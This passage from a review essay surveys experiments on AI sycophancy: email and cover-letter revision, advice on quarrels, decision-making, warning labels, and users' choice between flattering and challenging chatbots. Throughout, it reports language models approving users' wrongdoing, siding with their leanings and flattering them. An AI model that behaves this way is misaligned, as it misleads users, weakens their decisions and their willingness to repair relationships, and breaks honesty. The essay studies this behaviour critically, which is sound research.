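People with the objective version added the most words. After Naveed and Fain corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the objective and soft versions was statistically significant. It was eight words (95% confidence interval 3 to 14), enough to add an order number. A developer would care more about the comparison with the baseline, the assistant that a plainer one would replace. That difference was about six words, and chance could explain it. Edit distances were also largest with the objective version, but chance could explain those differences too.

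The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the versions. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, emails written with the objective version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the baseline, with a confidence interval from 0.13 points lower to 0.18 points higher, so a large effect on grades is unlikely in either direction. But the average email improved by only 0.3 points, so the objective version could have reduced that improvement by about two-fifths or increased it by about three-fifths.

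Nor did people cut the plainer conversations short. They had about three exchanges per email whichever version they used, although only two were compulsory.

### Weaknesses of the email experiment

The number of words users added is a weak measure of whether they acted on the comments, because Naveed and Fain did not match each edit with the comment that prompted it. Someone who follows advice to cut an angry sentence, for example, makes her email shorter. Naveed and Fain also don't report how many faults each version mentioned. The objective version had instructions to flag problems even when nobody asked, so its users may have fixed more faults while acting on a smaller share of the comments.

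The rules against rewriting may also have made the four versions more alike. Naveed and Fain gave every version the same extra instructions, which said its job was to help people improve their writing and listed what each email should contain. The hard-sycophantic version was therefore told to avoid criticism but also had instructions that could lead it to point out missing content. An assistant used at home has no such list. The writers also had the list, so they could find some of the gaps themselves.

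No group revised without comments. Some of the improvement probably came from rereading the draft, and people would have gained that much with any assistant or none.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal differences in quality. Nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, yet the grading scheme came from the TOEFL, a test for people who speak English as a foreign language. The grading model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had instructions to consider vocabulary, grammar and politeness as well as whether the email fulfilled its task. The task did not call for an order number, so an email without one could presumably get full marks, though a customer-service clerk might have graded these emails quite differently.

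The experiment also can't separate the effect of praise from the effects of agreement and tone, so a developer who removed only the praise might see a smaller effect, or none.

### Lower ratings for the plainer assistant

Naveed and Fain asked 200 other people, rather than the email writers, what they thought of the chatbot. These people discussed three questions with one of the same four versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

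After adjustment, the objective version scored lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, but the baseline's average ratings for satisfaction and trust were already above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

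Despite the objective version's low ratings, people changed their opinion about as often with it (36% of discussions) as with the baseline (38%). Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline.

No participant both rated the assistant and revised an email with it, so the two studies together don't establish that people dislike a plain assistant but act on its comments anyway, though that may be true. Someone might resent a chatbot for disputing her views on plastics but be grateful when it points out a gap in her complaint. The policy questions also had no right answer, so people could reasonably have seen the pushback as argument for its own sake.

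### A kind summary after harsh criticism

Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, came closer to isolating the effect of kindness by adding something pleasant to harsh criticism without softening the criticism itself. They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job creating social-media content. A few days later, each person received 150 to 200 words of criticism that GPT-4 had written about their letter, following instructions to be strict and harsh. One applicant read that their letter was too informal and that degrees in marine biology and neurobiology had little to do with the job.

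For a randomly chosen half, the same model then restated the criticism positively in a summary of about 50 words. It called that applicant's letter a promising foundation and described the feedback as a splendid opportunity to refine it. The summary was not a positive buffer, because it came after the criticism. It also contained more than praise, since it repeated some of the advice in gentler words. Yang and colleagues told people only at the end that an AI had written the feedback.

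Everyone then revised their letter and had to lengthen it to at least 280 words. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose graded the revised letters.

| Outcome | Criticism only | Criticism and summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback seemed (1–7) | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Sense of autonomy while revising (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.98 |
| Sense of competence while revising (1–7) | 4.39 | 5.02 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1–7) | 5.45 | 6.17 |
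| Own rating of effort and quality (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.62 |
| Graders' rating of the revised letter (4–20) | 13.1 | 13.3 |

The summary made people feel better in almost every way that Yang and colleagues measured. But their self-efficacy, the belief that they could write a good cover letter, tended to fall after the criticism, and the summary made no significant difference to this. The summary also did not make the feedback seem more useful.

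The summary had no detectable effect on what people did. People changed about the same amount of text with or without it, and their revised letters were about equally good. Yet those who had read it thought they had worked harder and written better letters. Anyone relying only on these self-reports would have concluded that kindness makes people revise more and to better effect.

With groups of 63 and 74 people, the experiment would probably have detected a medium effect (d = 0.5) but would have missed a small one (d = 0.2) about four times in five. The minimum length also forced everyone to revise, which could have hidden an effect on people who would otherwise have given up. One person who got no summary said they felt attacked and so changed only a few things.

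#### The effect of an unearned score

Yang and colleagues tested something closer to flattery by randomly assigning each person's letter a score of either 4 or 2 out of 5, which the person saw before the criticism. Many of the people who saw a 4 therefore received a favourable score that their letter did not deserve.

People given a high score revised their drafts less than people given a low one, as the all-clear hypothesis predicts, even though the criticism that followed was equally harsh. Yang and colleagues compared the words in each first draft with those in its revision, on a scale where 1 means the two are essentially the same. The average was 0.87 after the high score and 0.81 after the low one, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

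However, graders rated both groups' letters about the same, so the extra revision did not produce better letters. The experiment also had no group without a score, so the high score may have made people complacent, or the low score may have alarmed them into changing more than they needed to. If the high score made people complacent, developers should be able to increase revision just by removing inflated appraisals, but if the low score caused the difference, the assistant would have to give bad news explicitly.

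The result seems to conflict with the maths experiment by Prochazka and colleagues, in which general positive statements led students to prepare for longer. This may be because the score was a judgement of the work, whereas those statements mostly conveyed goodwill. But the friendly summary in the cover-letter experiment didn't increase revision either.

### Many corrections at once

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which students who got longer lists of comments revised better. This is relevant because a more honest assistant would mention more faults, and a long list might overwhelm people even if every item were fair. In the trial, 11 teaching assistants commented on first drafts of essays in an introductory economics course with 354 students. For a randomly chosen half of the students, a program called FeedbackWriter showed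 the teaching assistants an AI-written suggestion for each item in the marking scheme, which they could use, edit or ignore. The two halves swapped for the second essay.

Teaching assistants made an average of 10.5 comments on each first draft of the first essay with the AI's help and 6.6 without it. On the second essay, they averaged 15.1 comments with the AI and 7.5 without it. The students who got more comments scored about five percentage points higher on their final drafts after adjustment (d = 0.50).

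The longer lists were also kinder and more specific. Lu and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments, and it classed 97% of the AI-assisted ones as supportive in tone, compared with 81% of the others. Among comments about problems or solutions, it classed 89% of the AI-assisted ones as actionable, compared with 76% of the others. The trial can't show whether the number, tone or content of the comments made the difference, but it suggests that people can cope with up to twice as much criticism if it is friendly and tells them what to do.

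Each AI-written comment about a fault that the teaching assistants passed on was associated with a gain of about half a percentage point in the final draft's score. AI-written praise had no such association, so it seems to have contributed little. This is only a correlation, because the teaching assistants decided which comments to use. The program offered praise only when it judged that the essay had met an item in the marking scheme, so the praise wasn't flattery. But the result fits the finding by Wisniewski and colleagues that feedback helps more when it contains more information.

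There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the benefit. First, Lu and colleagues scored the drafts with the same AI procedure that had generated the suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions were likely to score well. The procedure did match about 85% of a human expert's judgements on 60 essays. Second, although the comments improved their essays, the students did not do detectably better on a later test of the economics. That matters more in a course than it does for a complaint about headphones.

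#### Discouragement among novice counsellors

Constant correction discouraged some people in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* by Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026). In the study, 94 novice counsellors practised by texting with AI-simulated patients. Half of them, chosen at random, could also see AI comments on their replies during the main practice session. The comments covered both strengths and weaknesses and included suggestions for other wording.

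One counsellor, who got suggestions on six of seven replies, said it felt "like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Another was upset that the comments kept making the same point. Some worried that following the suggestions would make them sound generic.

These remarks come from a few interviews, so they don't show how common discouragement was. About three-quarters of all participants found the AI's feedback constructive and helpful. Discouragement also didn't necessarily stop people from using the comments. The counsellor with six suggestions also described being stuck in a conversation until the feedback suggested a question they would otherwise have missed.

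The group with feedback clearly did better on empathy. The share of replies that a program classified as showing strong empathy fell by about 10 percentage points after practice alone and rose by about 5 points after practice with feedback. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the groups was large (d = 0.72). People who practised without feedback nevertheless became more confident in skills such as listening and asking open questions.

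The session took 75 minutes, so the study can't show whether discouraged counsellors would eventually stop practising. Louie and colleagues suggest the AI could group similar errors and illustrate each group with one example. For an email with three missing details, that might mean one comment that lists all three, so the user would learn about every fault but feel corrected only once.

### Why people ignore AI comments

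People who ignore an AI's comments often say the comments were no use to them. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who had reviewed papers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In the 2025 round, an AI sent some reviewers private comments on reviews they had already submitted. It looked for vague remarks, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. Reviewers could choose whether to revise.

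Of the 51 reviewers who answered the survey, 40 said they had intended to revise and 29 said they did. At least 11 didn't follow through, which is a reason to distrust experiments that measure only intentions. Revision was probably rarer among reviewers in general, because people who answer a survey about feedback are likely to be more interested in it than most. Chen and colleagues cite the conference's trial of more than 20,000 reviews, in which reviewers revised only about a quarter of them.

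Most of those who explained why they hadn't revised complained about the comments' content, which they found redundant, too general, or concerned only with wording. One blamed laziness. A few interviewees objected to being corrected at all, and one compared the AI to a critic who turns up after the work is finished. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, though the correlation was modest (−0.30).

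The AI's comments were courteous. The example that Chen and colleagues reproduce thanks the reviewer for contributing and calls one suggestion helpful. Courtesy was evidently not enough to make people act on comments they found empty, but the survey did not compare these comments with a blunter version, so it can't show whether the courtesy helped.

People in the cover-letter experiment gave similar reasons. When Yang and colleagues asked them what had influenced their revisions, 38 of the 137 mentioned the quality of the feedback, 5 its tone and 13 an emotional reaction. People may not know their own motives, and some may have called the feedback poor because it hurt. But if these answers are roughly right, a developer would gain more from making comments specific than from making them pleasant.

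#### People who never ask

The experiments on emails and cover letters gave everyone feedback, but chatbot users get it only if they ask. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied people who could choose whether to get feedback, following 52,000 players on the chess website Lichess for more than five years. After any game, a player could get a free AI analysis that rated every move and showed the best alternative, with virtually no flattery.

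Only 29% of players requested AI analysis of even one of their first 50 games, and these players tended to be more motivated and more skilled. Players who used the analysis seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for motivation. They found that the feedback itself had no effect on learning, on average.

This doesn't mean that plain feedback is useless for emails, since a player can't correct a finished game. But because feedback was compulsory in the email experiment, it gives some evidence of how people respond to plain comments they're given and very little of how many people would seek them out.

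### Following bad advice

Acting on a comment helps only if the comment is right. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether students could tell good AI suggestions from bad ones. Students in a data science course each wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each proposal. Four suggestions were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The students then chose which suggestions the AI should carry out.

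The main comparison involved 129 students. Those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Nearly a third of them accepted all eight suggestions, typically in under a minute, even though an on-screen note warned that AI content can include mistakes. Other students, chosen at random, also had to write a brief reason for each decision. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions but only 41% of the flawed ones.

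Ranking these two groups by uptake would put the wrong one first. Of four sound and four flawed suggestions, students who simply chose accepted an average of about 5.8, of which 3.2 were sound, while students who gave reasons accepted about 5.1, of which 3.4 were sound. Uptake was about an eighth lower among students who gave reasons, but a larger share of the advice they followed was sound. Lower uptake in an experiment that removed an assistant's flattery could reflect the same effect, if the plainer manner made people think harder about each comment.

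Having to give reasons did not make the students judge the suggestions carefully. Many of their reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were vague, such as "worth adding", and some students repeated the AI's own argument for the change. Accepting a suggestion was also unusually easy in this experiment, because the AI did the rewriting. In the email experiment, people had to make each change themselves, which gave them a reason to ignore advice whether it was good or bad.

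A sycophantic assistant can also leave a mistake in place by agreeing with it. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2026), *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Novices are especially vulnerable because they may not know enough to notice that the assistant has agreed with something false, so they could follow every suggestion and still be wrong.

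## Experiments with AI advice on decisions and disputes

People also ask assistants whether they handled a quarrel well or which of two options to choose. Acting on the feedback then means changing a decision or doing something about the quarrel, rather than revising a draft. Suppose the woman with the wrong headphones finds out that her brother placed the order, shouts at him in front of his children, and then asks a chatbot whether she went too far. She will probably do nothing more if the reply is that anyone would have been angry. If the reply is that she humiliated him, she might apologise, or she might decide that a chatbot can't understand her family.

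### How often assistants side with users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 language models and people approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

On a set of 3,027 requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues write that the models approved 48% more than people, or 49% more in their summary. These figures must be in percentage points, which means the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. A relative increase would put the models at about 58%, but the paper explains that the bars in its chart show differences from the 39% baseline, and the technology news site The Decoder gives those differences as 38 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model.

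For the typical model, this rate covers only 885 of the 3,027 replies, presumably because the others took no clear side.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved of the writer in 51% of cases. They also approved 47% of the time when the user described something harmful or dishonest, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

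### Willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The quarrels again came from posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

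Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
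| Imagined quarrel, human or AI adviser | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their ratings, people who were told they were in the wrong were less sure of themselves and more willing to make amends than the other group, which suggests that people don't generally ignore unwelcome verdicts. The differences were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had made up their minds about those long ago.

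Ratings of willingness measure only stated intentions, but the letters people wrote to the other person are slightly closer to behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in their letter, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

The experiments had no group without advice, so the difference could come from approval making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. They also didn't test neutral replies, which Cheng and colleagues found people often took as approval. A developer who merely stops an assistant from taking the user's side might therefore see a smaller change than the one in the table.

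The experiments also didn't establish who was at fault in the real quarrels, so we don't know how many of the participants ought to have apologised. The critical chatbot disapproved of them regardless, and may have made some more willing to apologise to someone who had treated them badly. None of these experiments tested an honest assistant, which would disapprove only when the user was in the wrong.

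Approving replies were also much less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An approving chatbot might never mention how the woman's brother felt in front of his children, and that omission may matter as much as the approval.

People nevertheless rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of using the adviser again was about 13% higher after those replies. The replies that made people more willing to apologise received lower ratings, so ratings would have been a poor guide here to whether people would act on the advice.

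### Warm and neutral wording

In the first experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Some people read a warm, informal reply and others a neutral, machine-like one, and each kind could approve or disapprove. Tone did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how much approval or disapproval affected them.

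If kindness makes criticism easier to accept, as the buffer hypothesis holds, people who read a warm disapproving reply should have been readier to apologise than people who read a neutral one. That last result showed no clear sign of this.

An experiment of this size would detect a small overall effect of tone (d = 0.2) about four times in five. It would be less likely to detect an effect of warmth on criticism alone, because only half the participants read criticism. It also tested a warm tone, which is not the same as praise. The participants were imagining someone else's quarrel as their own, so they had less pride to protect than the woman who shouted at her brother.

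Still, the result suggests that a developer can keep an assistant's warm tone without weakening its criticism. It also means that a colder tone would probably not make a sycophantic assistant's users more willing to apologise.

In the second experiment, some people believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the replies lower, but the verdicts affected them just as much.

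### Decisions with and without an assistant

Cheng and colleagues compared only approval with disapproval, so they could not tell how either compares with no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included decisions that people made without a chatbot.

About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. They might divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, choose how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each, or decide how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Many of the decisions could affect their own pay. After reading about each decision, they indicated which way they were leaning.

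People were then randomly assigned to make their final choice straight away, to chat first for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or to chat first with a version also instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. Both versions ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the other version. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing points on average, with no clear trend after 2024. The ordinary chatbot was somewhat more sycophantic than most of them.

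#### Convergence

The main outcome was whether advice pushed people further in the direction they were leaning. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people leaning towards the stock fund invest $700 in it on average, and people leaning towards savings invest $300 in it. If a chatbot encourages each person's leaning, these averages might move to $750 and $250, widening the gap from $400 to $500, which Conlon and Schwardmann call divergence. If the averages move to $660 and $340 instead, the gap shrinks to $320, which is convergence.

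To combine the 30 tasks, the researchers measured each choice in standard deviations. Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups averaged 1.03. A chat with the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.216, or about a fifth, with both groups moving toward each other by roughly equal amounts.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.033, which is not significantly different from zero. The added sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence, but it didn't drive the groups further apart than they would have been without advice. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% of them predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

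The paper appears to contain two errors. The text gives the convergence in people's first five tasks as 1.79 standard deviations, but the corresponding table gives 0.179. The larger figure exceeds the whole gap and would mean that the two groups had swapped places. The text also links less convergence to a greater share of opposing arguments, but the results link it to a greater share of supporting arguments, which fits the rest of the paper.

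Convergence may not benefit people, since someone can be talked out of a good decision. Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The other 23 had no correct answer, so there is no way to tell whether people chose better. People became more confident with either chatbot. On these 23 tasks, the more sycophantic one raised confidence more, although it changed their choices less.

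However, they rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This doesn't contradict the preference for approval that Cheng and colleagues found, because their study compared approval with disapproval, while this one compared a lot of validation with even more.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested adding sycophancy to an ordinary assistant, but not removing it. If the same trend held at lower levels of sycophancy, an assistant that raised equal numbers of supporting and opposing points would make choices converge by about 0.36 instead of 0.216. This estimate extrapolates beyond what they tested, and it would be wrong if people stopped listening to an assistant that supported them less.

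### Arguments, agreement and praise

Conlon and Schwardmann also tried to find out which part of sycophancy affected people's choices. They used a language model to list the points the chatbot raised for and against the user's leaning in each conversation, and to rate how much the chatbot agreed with the user and how much it flattered her. When they used all three measures together to predict people's choices, the share of points supporting the user's leaning was the strongest predictor and flattery was the weakest.

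If this reflects cause and effect, removing compliments but leaving one-sided arguments would achieve little. However, the ranking doesn't hold in conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot alone, where flattery predicted choices at least as well as agreement did. Flattery is also hard to measure. When research assistants rated some of the same conversations, their flattery ratings correlated at only 0.22, and that much noise can make flattery look less important than it is.

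#### A spoonful of sugar

They also looked for signs that people accept criticism more readily when it comes with support. In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, each additional opposing point was associated with about 0.24 standard deviations more convergence. This link was almost exactly as strong in conversations that also contained more supporting points. One more supporting point changed it by 0.003, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.06 in either direction. The link between facts and convergence was also not clearly stronger when the chatbot offered more support.

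This counts against the buffer hypothesis, but the evidence is only correlational. Nobody randomly assigned the number of points in a conversation, and a person who already has doubts may ask questions that draw out objections. The "sugar" was also measured by the number of supporting arguments, not the flattery rating. A person could hear several arguments for the stock fund, such as its higher returns, without hearing any praise of herself. Finally, the conversations were about what to do with money or time, where an objection is less likely to hurt than a criticism of someone's writing.

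### Political opinions and trust

Sycophancy may have more effect on opinions that people hold strongly. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues, who conclude that people like sycophantic AI, often fail to notice the sycophancy, and may become overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann report, however, that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes to the four divisive political issues in that research. Only chatbots explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes changed them.

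That is broadly similar to the results for economic decisions, where the ordinary chatbot did not push people apart but extra sycophancy did make a difference. Plain disagreement can also move opinions. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the objective chatbot shifted people further towards rejecting the statement under discussion than the ordinary one did.

*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (University of Florida, 2026) reports an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot was not especially friendly, people trusted it more if it agreed with them, but when it was friendly, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. People's attitudes to the cars hardly changed.

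### Discounting expected flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount flattery they have come to expect. If so, an AI assistant's praise need not mislead users who know it tends to flatter.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her email is good. She knows from experience that the assistant praises 95% of good drafts and 80% of bad ones. When it praises hers, she should conclude that

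chance the email is good = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

The praise has barely changed her mind. If the assistant praised 80% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, the same calculation would give 80%.

| Assistant | Praises good drafts | Praises bad drafts | Her belief after praise | Her belief after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

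A user who discounts the flattering assistant's praise avoids overconfidence, but she still lacks the information it failed to give. Four out of five people with bad drafts hear praise from it and learn almost nothing, while the discerning assistant lets four out of five know that something is wrong. A user who mistakes the flattering assistant for the discerning one is even worse off, because after hearing praise she is 80% sure her draft is good when she should be 54% sure.

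#### The model for decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's own model concerns choices that can be higher or lower, such as how much to invest. The assistant has an honest estimate of the best choice and shifts it towards the user's leaning by some amount, the slant. The user subtracts the slant she expects and then averages the result with her own view, giving the assistant's corrected advice a weight w between 0 and 1. For two users who lean in opposite directions,

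change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap].

The assistant's slant makes a difference only if the two users didn't expect it. If it is exactly what they expect, the first term disappears. Both users correct for the slant and move towards the same estimate, so their choices converge however sycophantic the assistant is.

The table below uses invented numbers, with an original gap of 1 and a weight of 0.2, chosen so that the first two rows roughly match the experiment's results. The last two rows apply the same formula to an assistant without any slant, which Conlon and Schwardmann did not test.

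| Assistant | Actual slant | Expected slant | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, familiar to its users | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| More sycophantic than users expect | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Plain, when users still expect slant | 0 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Plain, once users have adjusted | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

On this model, making an assistant plainer would at first move people further from their initial leanings, because they would keep discounting for flattery that was no longer there. This extra effect would fade as they got used to the change, so a test in the first week could exaggerate the lasting effect. During that week, users would also undervalue praise they had earned.

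Removing flattery could still have a lasting benefit if the flattery had been unpredictable. In the model, w is smaller when users are less sure how much slant to expect:

w = U / (U + A + S),

where U is the variance of the user's own uncertainty, A is the variance of the assistant's errors, and S is the variance of its slant from one assistant to another. If U is 1 and A and S are both 2, then w is 0.2. If the slant becomes perfectly predictable, S is zero and w rises to 0.33. People would then give the advice more weight because they knew how to read it.

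#### Evidence for discounting

The experiment provides some indirect support for the model. People who use AI at least weekly should know better how it tends to respond, and their choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot, compared with 0.10 for people who use AI less often. But frequent users also found the chatbot more useful and enjoyable, so they may have paid more attention to it.

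The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives a similar hint. Approval had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, and they would see no reason to discount the approval.

The model is least convincing when a sycophantic reply leaves things out. A user who suspects flattery can lower her opinion of her email, but she still won't know that the order number is missing. The model assumes that the assistant's message is always its honest estimate plus a slant, so the user can recover the estimate by subtracting the slant. She can't do this with a reply that mentions only the polite greeting, because it contains no such estimate.

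Batista and Griffiths (2026), whom Conlon and Schwardmann cite, studied a related problem using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test only sequences that fit, so they never find out that any increasing numbers would do. Batista and Griffiths found that using AI may make this confirmation bias worse. An AI can keep supplying examples that fit the user's guess without stating anything false, and the user has no obvious way to tell how much to discount its feedback.

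### Warnings about sycophancy

If people discount the flattery they expect, telling them to expect more should make them discount more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can test this. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

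The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another saw one that identified the chatbot as an AI. A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The table shows effect sizes for the two explicit warnings, compared with no banner.

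| Outcome | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the first three rows are statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them. That seems to contradict the discounting model, because people who trusted the chatbot less should also have given less weight to its approval.

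The contradiction is weaker than it looks. The fall in how far people felt in the right (0.08 and 0.09) is almost as large as the fall in how objective the chatbot seemed (0.11). Only the fall in perceived objectivity is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat effects below 0.15 as too small to matter, and the confidence intervals for feeling in the right extend past that threshold, to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small amount of additional discounting is quite possible. The evidence against the model is firmer for willingness to repair, because the interval for the stronger warning excludes an increase of more than 0.09.

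Even on the most favourable reading, warnings have a modest effect. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people who received approval from the AI felt more in the right than those who received disapproval, by about 0.6 standard deviations (a rough calculation from the published confidence interval). A reduction of 0.20 would offset only about a third of that difference.

The model could still hold if the warnings had little to offset. This would be the case if people already discount a chatbot's approval, so that it leaves them about as sure of themselves as before. Most of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found would then come from disapproval, which people take seriously because they don't expect it. Neither experiment can rule this out, because neither had a group without a chatbot. But the warnings did lower trust, which suggests that at least some people learned something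 from them that they hadn't already allowed for.

Ibrahim and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that sycophancy works more through feelings than through beliefs about the chatbot. The warnings hardly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. The researchers also point out that people tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves, so a woman might accept that chatbots flatter people and still believe that the one she used was right about her brother. If either explanation is correct, users won't reliably correct for flattery even when they know about it.

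Warnings can work against other kinds of influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 people across two studies talked to a chatbot instructed to change one of their attitudes or beliefs. Warnings reduced its persuasive effect by about 46%. Those people had a reason to resist because the chatbot was trying to talk them out of something they believed, whereas people rarely feel a need to resist being told that they are right. The political subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

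## Whether people return to an assistant that flatters less

People can act on an assistant's criticism only while they still use the assistant. Removing flattery could therefore do harm if it drives some users away, even if everyone who stays acts on every comment. The amount of harm depends on where those who leave go for feedback. In the invented example where users fix 36% of their faults with a plain assistant and 24% with a flattering one, the plain assistant lost its whole advantage when a third of its users left and got no other feedback. If that third switch to a flattering rival instead, they fix 24% of their faults, and the average across all the original users is 32%. The developer has lost customers, but users as a whole are still better off than when the assistant flattered them. Some of those who leave might also ask a friend, who could be blunter than either assistant.

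### A choice between three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* provides the most direct evidence on which assistant people would go back to. It reports five studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In one of the studies, 500 Americans described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, the challenging version questioned it, and the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. People saw the versions only as Models A, B and C, and afterward picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

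Participants picked the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen version had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

The same figure means that 45.4% preferred a chatbot that didn't validate them. The share might have been higher with a better alternative. A second pass through the model removed any validating or affirming language from the neutral version's replies, so nobody could choose an assistant that praised what deserved praise and criticised the rest. The paper also doesn't describe anyone having to keep using the version they picked, so the choice apparently had no consequences for them.

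Sycophancy probably appeals most when people discuss personal troubles. When the researchers asked 228 other people what they wanted from a conversation about such troubles, they valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but valued information about equally from both. Yet in a study of 391 people, a sycophantic chatbot scored higher than a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making people feel validated (d = 0.73), with no clear difference in information (d = 0.07). The woman with the wrong headphones wants to know what her email lacks, so she may have less reason to prefer the sycophantic version than someone whose marriage is in trouble.

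### Three weeks with the same chatbot

The longest of the five studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three versions of the chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise.

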